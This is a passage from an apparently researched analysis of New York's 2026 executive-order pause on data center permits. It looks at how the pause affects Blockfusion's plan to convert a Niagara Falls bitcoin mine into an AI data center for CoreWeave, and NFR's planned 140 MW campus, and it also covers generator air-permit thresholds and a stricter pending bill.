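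Building in stages probably wouldn't help either. The first 25 MW of computing would need about 31 MW in total, but the order counts facilities on the same site together, so the rest of the mine would count too. A lawyer for DataBank, which is expanding a data center in Orangetown, north of New York City, seems to read the order this way. He told the Rockland County Business Journal that the 15 MW second phase was exempt and that the site stayed under 50 MW "even with both phases". New York's environmental review law also discourages developers from splitting up a project to avoid scrutiny.

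Davis Polk advises developers to consider whether they can shrink a project below 50 MW. If Blockfusion capped the whole site at 49 MW, it could fit about 39 MW of computing, less than half of the 85 MW in the June letter. At the average rent in the company's estimate, that would bring in about $86 million a year. The business would still be substantial, but much smaller than the one Blockfusion described to investors.

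Going from 50 MW to 106 MW is an expansion in any ordinary sense. It's harder to say whether a refit that uses the same amount of power counts as construction or expansion, because it's unclear whether a bitcoin mine was already a data center. A mine processes data, but it doesn't obviously provide storage, cloud computing or content delivery. If it isn't a data center, turning it into one looks like construction, but if it is, Blockfusion could argue that it is only replacing equipment in an existing data center.

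The same question has come up at a larger mine on Seneca Lake, about 100 miles to the east. Its owner, Vulcan Infrastructure and Power (formerly Greenidge Generation), wants to turn the 107 MW site into a data center and has asked for another 200 MW from the grid. Misdary (2026) reported in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* that DEC would not say whether the pause applied, only that it had received no new application about the change of use. Lisa Perfetto, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, argued that mining and running a data center aren't very different. She meant this as a criticism of Vulcan, but the argument could also help a miner that wanted to refit its site without using more power.

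The pause affects the project only if it needs a discretionary permit, most likely an air permit for diesel generators. Backing up even 50 MW would take about 17 to 25 large generators. In New York, small sources of air pollution usually only have to register, which the pause allows, but larger ones need a full permit.

A rough calculation suggests that Blockfusion would need a full permit unless it accepted a limit on how long the generators could run. Upstate, a site counts as a major source of nitrogen oxides at 100 tons a year. Regulators usually assume that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year unless its permit or registration sets a lower limit. At the federal emissions limit for large emergency diesels, 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour, 106 MW of generators at full power would emit 100 tons of mostly nitrogen oxides in about 134 hours, and 50 MW would do so in about 283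 hours.

A strict enough limit on running hours might therefore let Blockfusion register the generators and avoid the pause. The limit would have to allow enough hours for testing and long power cuts, and CoreWeave and the lenders would have to accept it. It would also make it harder for Blockfusion to earn money by switching to its own generators when the grid is short of power.

Blockfusion couldn't easily avoid the pause by saying the generators were for a cryptocurrency mine. According to Kosek and Lee, DEC can require applicants to state in writing whether an application relates to a data center.

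It is unclear whether Blockfusion had applied for any state permits by 14 July, or whether DEC had declared an application complete. If DEC had, the pause would not apply to the company. A complete application seems unlikely, since Blockfusion had announced its letter of intent only two weeks earlier, though it had been planning to expand since 2025.

CoreWeave presumably knew about the order when it signed the lease. It may have had advice that the first phase could go ahead, or it may have the right to end the lease if the permits aren't granted.

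### How much time the pause could cost

The pause may not delay the first hall by much if the study is finished on time. If Blockfusion had funding on 1 January 2027, the first hall would be ready between May and September 2028, based on the company's estimate of 16 to 20 months. A pause ending in mid-July 2027 would leave about 10 to 14 months to get the generator permit and install the machines. During the pause, Blockfusion could finish its designs, order equipment and do any work that needs only city permits.

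The effect on financing could be worse. Lenders usually want to see the main permits before they fund construction, so they could withhold money even if builders could work around the pause. In that case, Blockfusion would start its 16 to 20 months of construction in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and the first hall would open in late 2028 or 2029.

If the study took two years, Blockfusion might have a finished hall in 2028 without permission to install backup power. CoreWeave would be unlikely to accept it. The 300 MW campus is less urgent, because Blockfusion has not yet announced that it has bought the land or secured the power.

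### The Niagara Digital Campus

The pause poses a clearer problem for a new data center planned elsewhere in Niagara Falls. Niagara Falls Redevelopment (NFR), a local developer, wants to spend $1.5 billion on nine buildings using 140 MW, nearly three times the pause's threshold. The campus would need a state air permit for its diesel generators, according to *Hochul's Freeze Puts Niagara Falls' AI Future on Ice* (Parlato, 2026). NFR can't use the arguments about existing equipment because its project is new.

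Parlato advocates for the project and argues against the pause in the article, but its account of the project's history is still useful. NFR first proposed the data center in 2021. National Grid said in 2023 that its transmission lines could carry the 140 MW, and in April 2024 NFR asked the state's grid operator for a connection by June 2027. The city's Planning Board rejected a revised version in December 2025, but in June 2026 the City Council approved a settlement with NFR and the zoning for the campus. *Path Clearer for NFR Data Center* (Farina, 2026) reported that the settlement ended a land dispute between the city and the company. Hochul signed her order in July 2026.

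The pause has blocked the project's next big approval, but the delay may be modest because the grid connection wasn't due until June 2027, about a month before the pause is expected to end. NFR would still lose time on construction, which its consultant expects to take nine years.

NFR has its zoning and says it will pay for the campus privately, but it would build everything from scratch. Blockfusion has a working grid connection and a tenant, but hasn't announced how it will pay for construction. The two projects might also compete for power, though it's unclear whether they would depend on the same lines. Together they would need another 196 MW (140 MW for NFR and 56 MW for Blockfusion), and National Grid's advice in 2023 covered only NFR's share.

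### Arguments for and against the pause

Hochul's main argument is about electricity bills. Data centers had asked to connect nearly 12,000 MW to New York's grid by May 2026, and more than 8,000 MW of that had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Many of these projects will probably never open, but a utility that builds lines and substations for them may charge the cost to its other customers. Hochul wants developers to pay for the equipment they need. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) reports that she also cited water supplies and noise.

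Earthjustice (2026) welcomed the order for similar reasons, and added that new demand could keep fossil fuel plants running or lead companies to build more of them. It said one in four New Yorkers already can't afford their energy bills, and warned against making customers pay for infrastructure that serves "proposed facilities that may never materialize". Blockfusion's larger campus is an example of this risk. If a utility built a 375 MW connection and the company never raised the money, somebody would have to pay for the unused equipment.

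Business groups warned that the pause could hurt the state (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Their strongest point is probably that developers can go elsewhere. The pause won't reduce demand for computing, so another state could get the tax revenue and jobs, along with the pollution. Construction unions also opposed a freeze because they want the work. A consultant hired by NFR projected about 675 construction jobs a year and 550 permanent ones at the Niagara Digital Campus. In *Niagara Falls Project Answers the Concerns Behind New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Parlato put the benefit to the city at $414 million. These are promotional figures, and a developer seeking approval has an incentive to make them large.

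Supporters of the Niagara Falls project say the city is a better place for data centers than most because it has hydropower and strong transmission lines. The lines are a good argument, since using existing ones is cheaper than building more. The hydropower is a weaker argument, since a new data center wouldn't increase the supply.

The city's Planning Board and City Council reached opposite conclusions about NFR within about six months, though the council was also settling a land dispute. The council had also split over Blockfusion's mine in 2023. No city position on the plan to rent the site to CoreWeave has been found.

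Noise is the complaint people in Niagara Falls know best from the mining years. NFR says its campus wouldn't noticeably raise sound levels at nearby homes, but that conclusion comes from a study it commissioned. The state's environmental study also covers noise. Even with liquid cooling, Blockfusion's site would have noisy equipment outdoors, including dozens of diesel generators. Neighbors would probably want sound measurements from a similar data center before they believed a promise about noise.

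Local opposition can slow a project even if the state's pause doesn't cover it. DataBank's lawyer said the pause didn't apply to the company's expansion, but after months of protest, Orangetown's planning board voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review.

### The stricter bill

The legislature wants to go further than Hochul. On 4 June 2026 it passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Hochul issued an order instead of signing the bill. Her staff said an order was the fastest way to act while she continued to work with the legislature, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Her office described the bill as complex and in need of more work.

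About 200 supporters of the bill gathered in Lansing, in the Finger Lakes region, to urge Governor Hochul to sign it, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026), a staff report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. State senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, spoke at another rally on 2 December. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill was then making its way to the governor's desk. Parlato gives Hochul's deadline as 31 December.

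If she signs, Blockfusion would lose the option of staying under 50 MW, because even the first hall would need about 31 MW. The bill exempts projects that started construction before it takes effect, but Blockfusion isn't known to have started building any AI halls. It also exempts changes to existing approvals, which might help if the company already holds state permits it could amend.

Blockfusion might have a better argument under the bill than under the order. The order covers expansions, while Davis Polk describes the bill's pause as applying to new large data centers. The bill defines a data center broadly and sets the minimum at 1 MW, so the mine could count as an existing large data center. Even then, an existing large data center that adds 20 MW or more would have to pay for community benefits such as home energy upgrades and local infrastructure, according to Best Law Firms' *New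 York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Builders would also have to pay prevailing wages and use American iron and steel, which could raise the $900 million construction cost.

If Hochul signed the bill at the end of December and its pause began then, the pause would last until the end of 2027, more than five months after her own pause is expected to end. She could also veto the bill or negotiate changes to it.

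There is no known amendment to the order. In September, Hochul announced new transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) describes them as applying to data center developers and operators, but they seem to come from the RAISE Act, a state law aimed at the developers of AI models, so they probably don't affect permits for the Niagara Falls building.

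No lawsuit against the order has turned up, although Davis Wright Tremaine sees several possible grounds for one. A developer could argue that the governor lacks the power to suspend permits in this way, or that it has already invested too much for the state to change the rules. Blockfusion would have trouble making the second argument because it hasn't yet raised the money for its AI halls. It could still benefit if a developer with more at stake sued and won.
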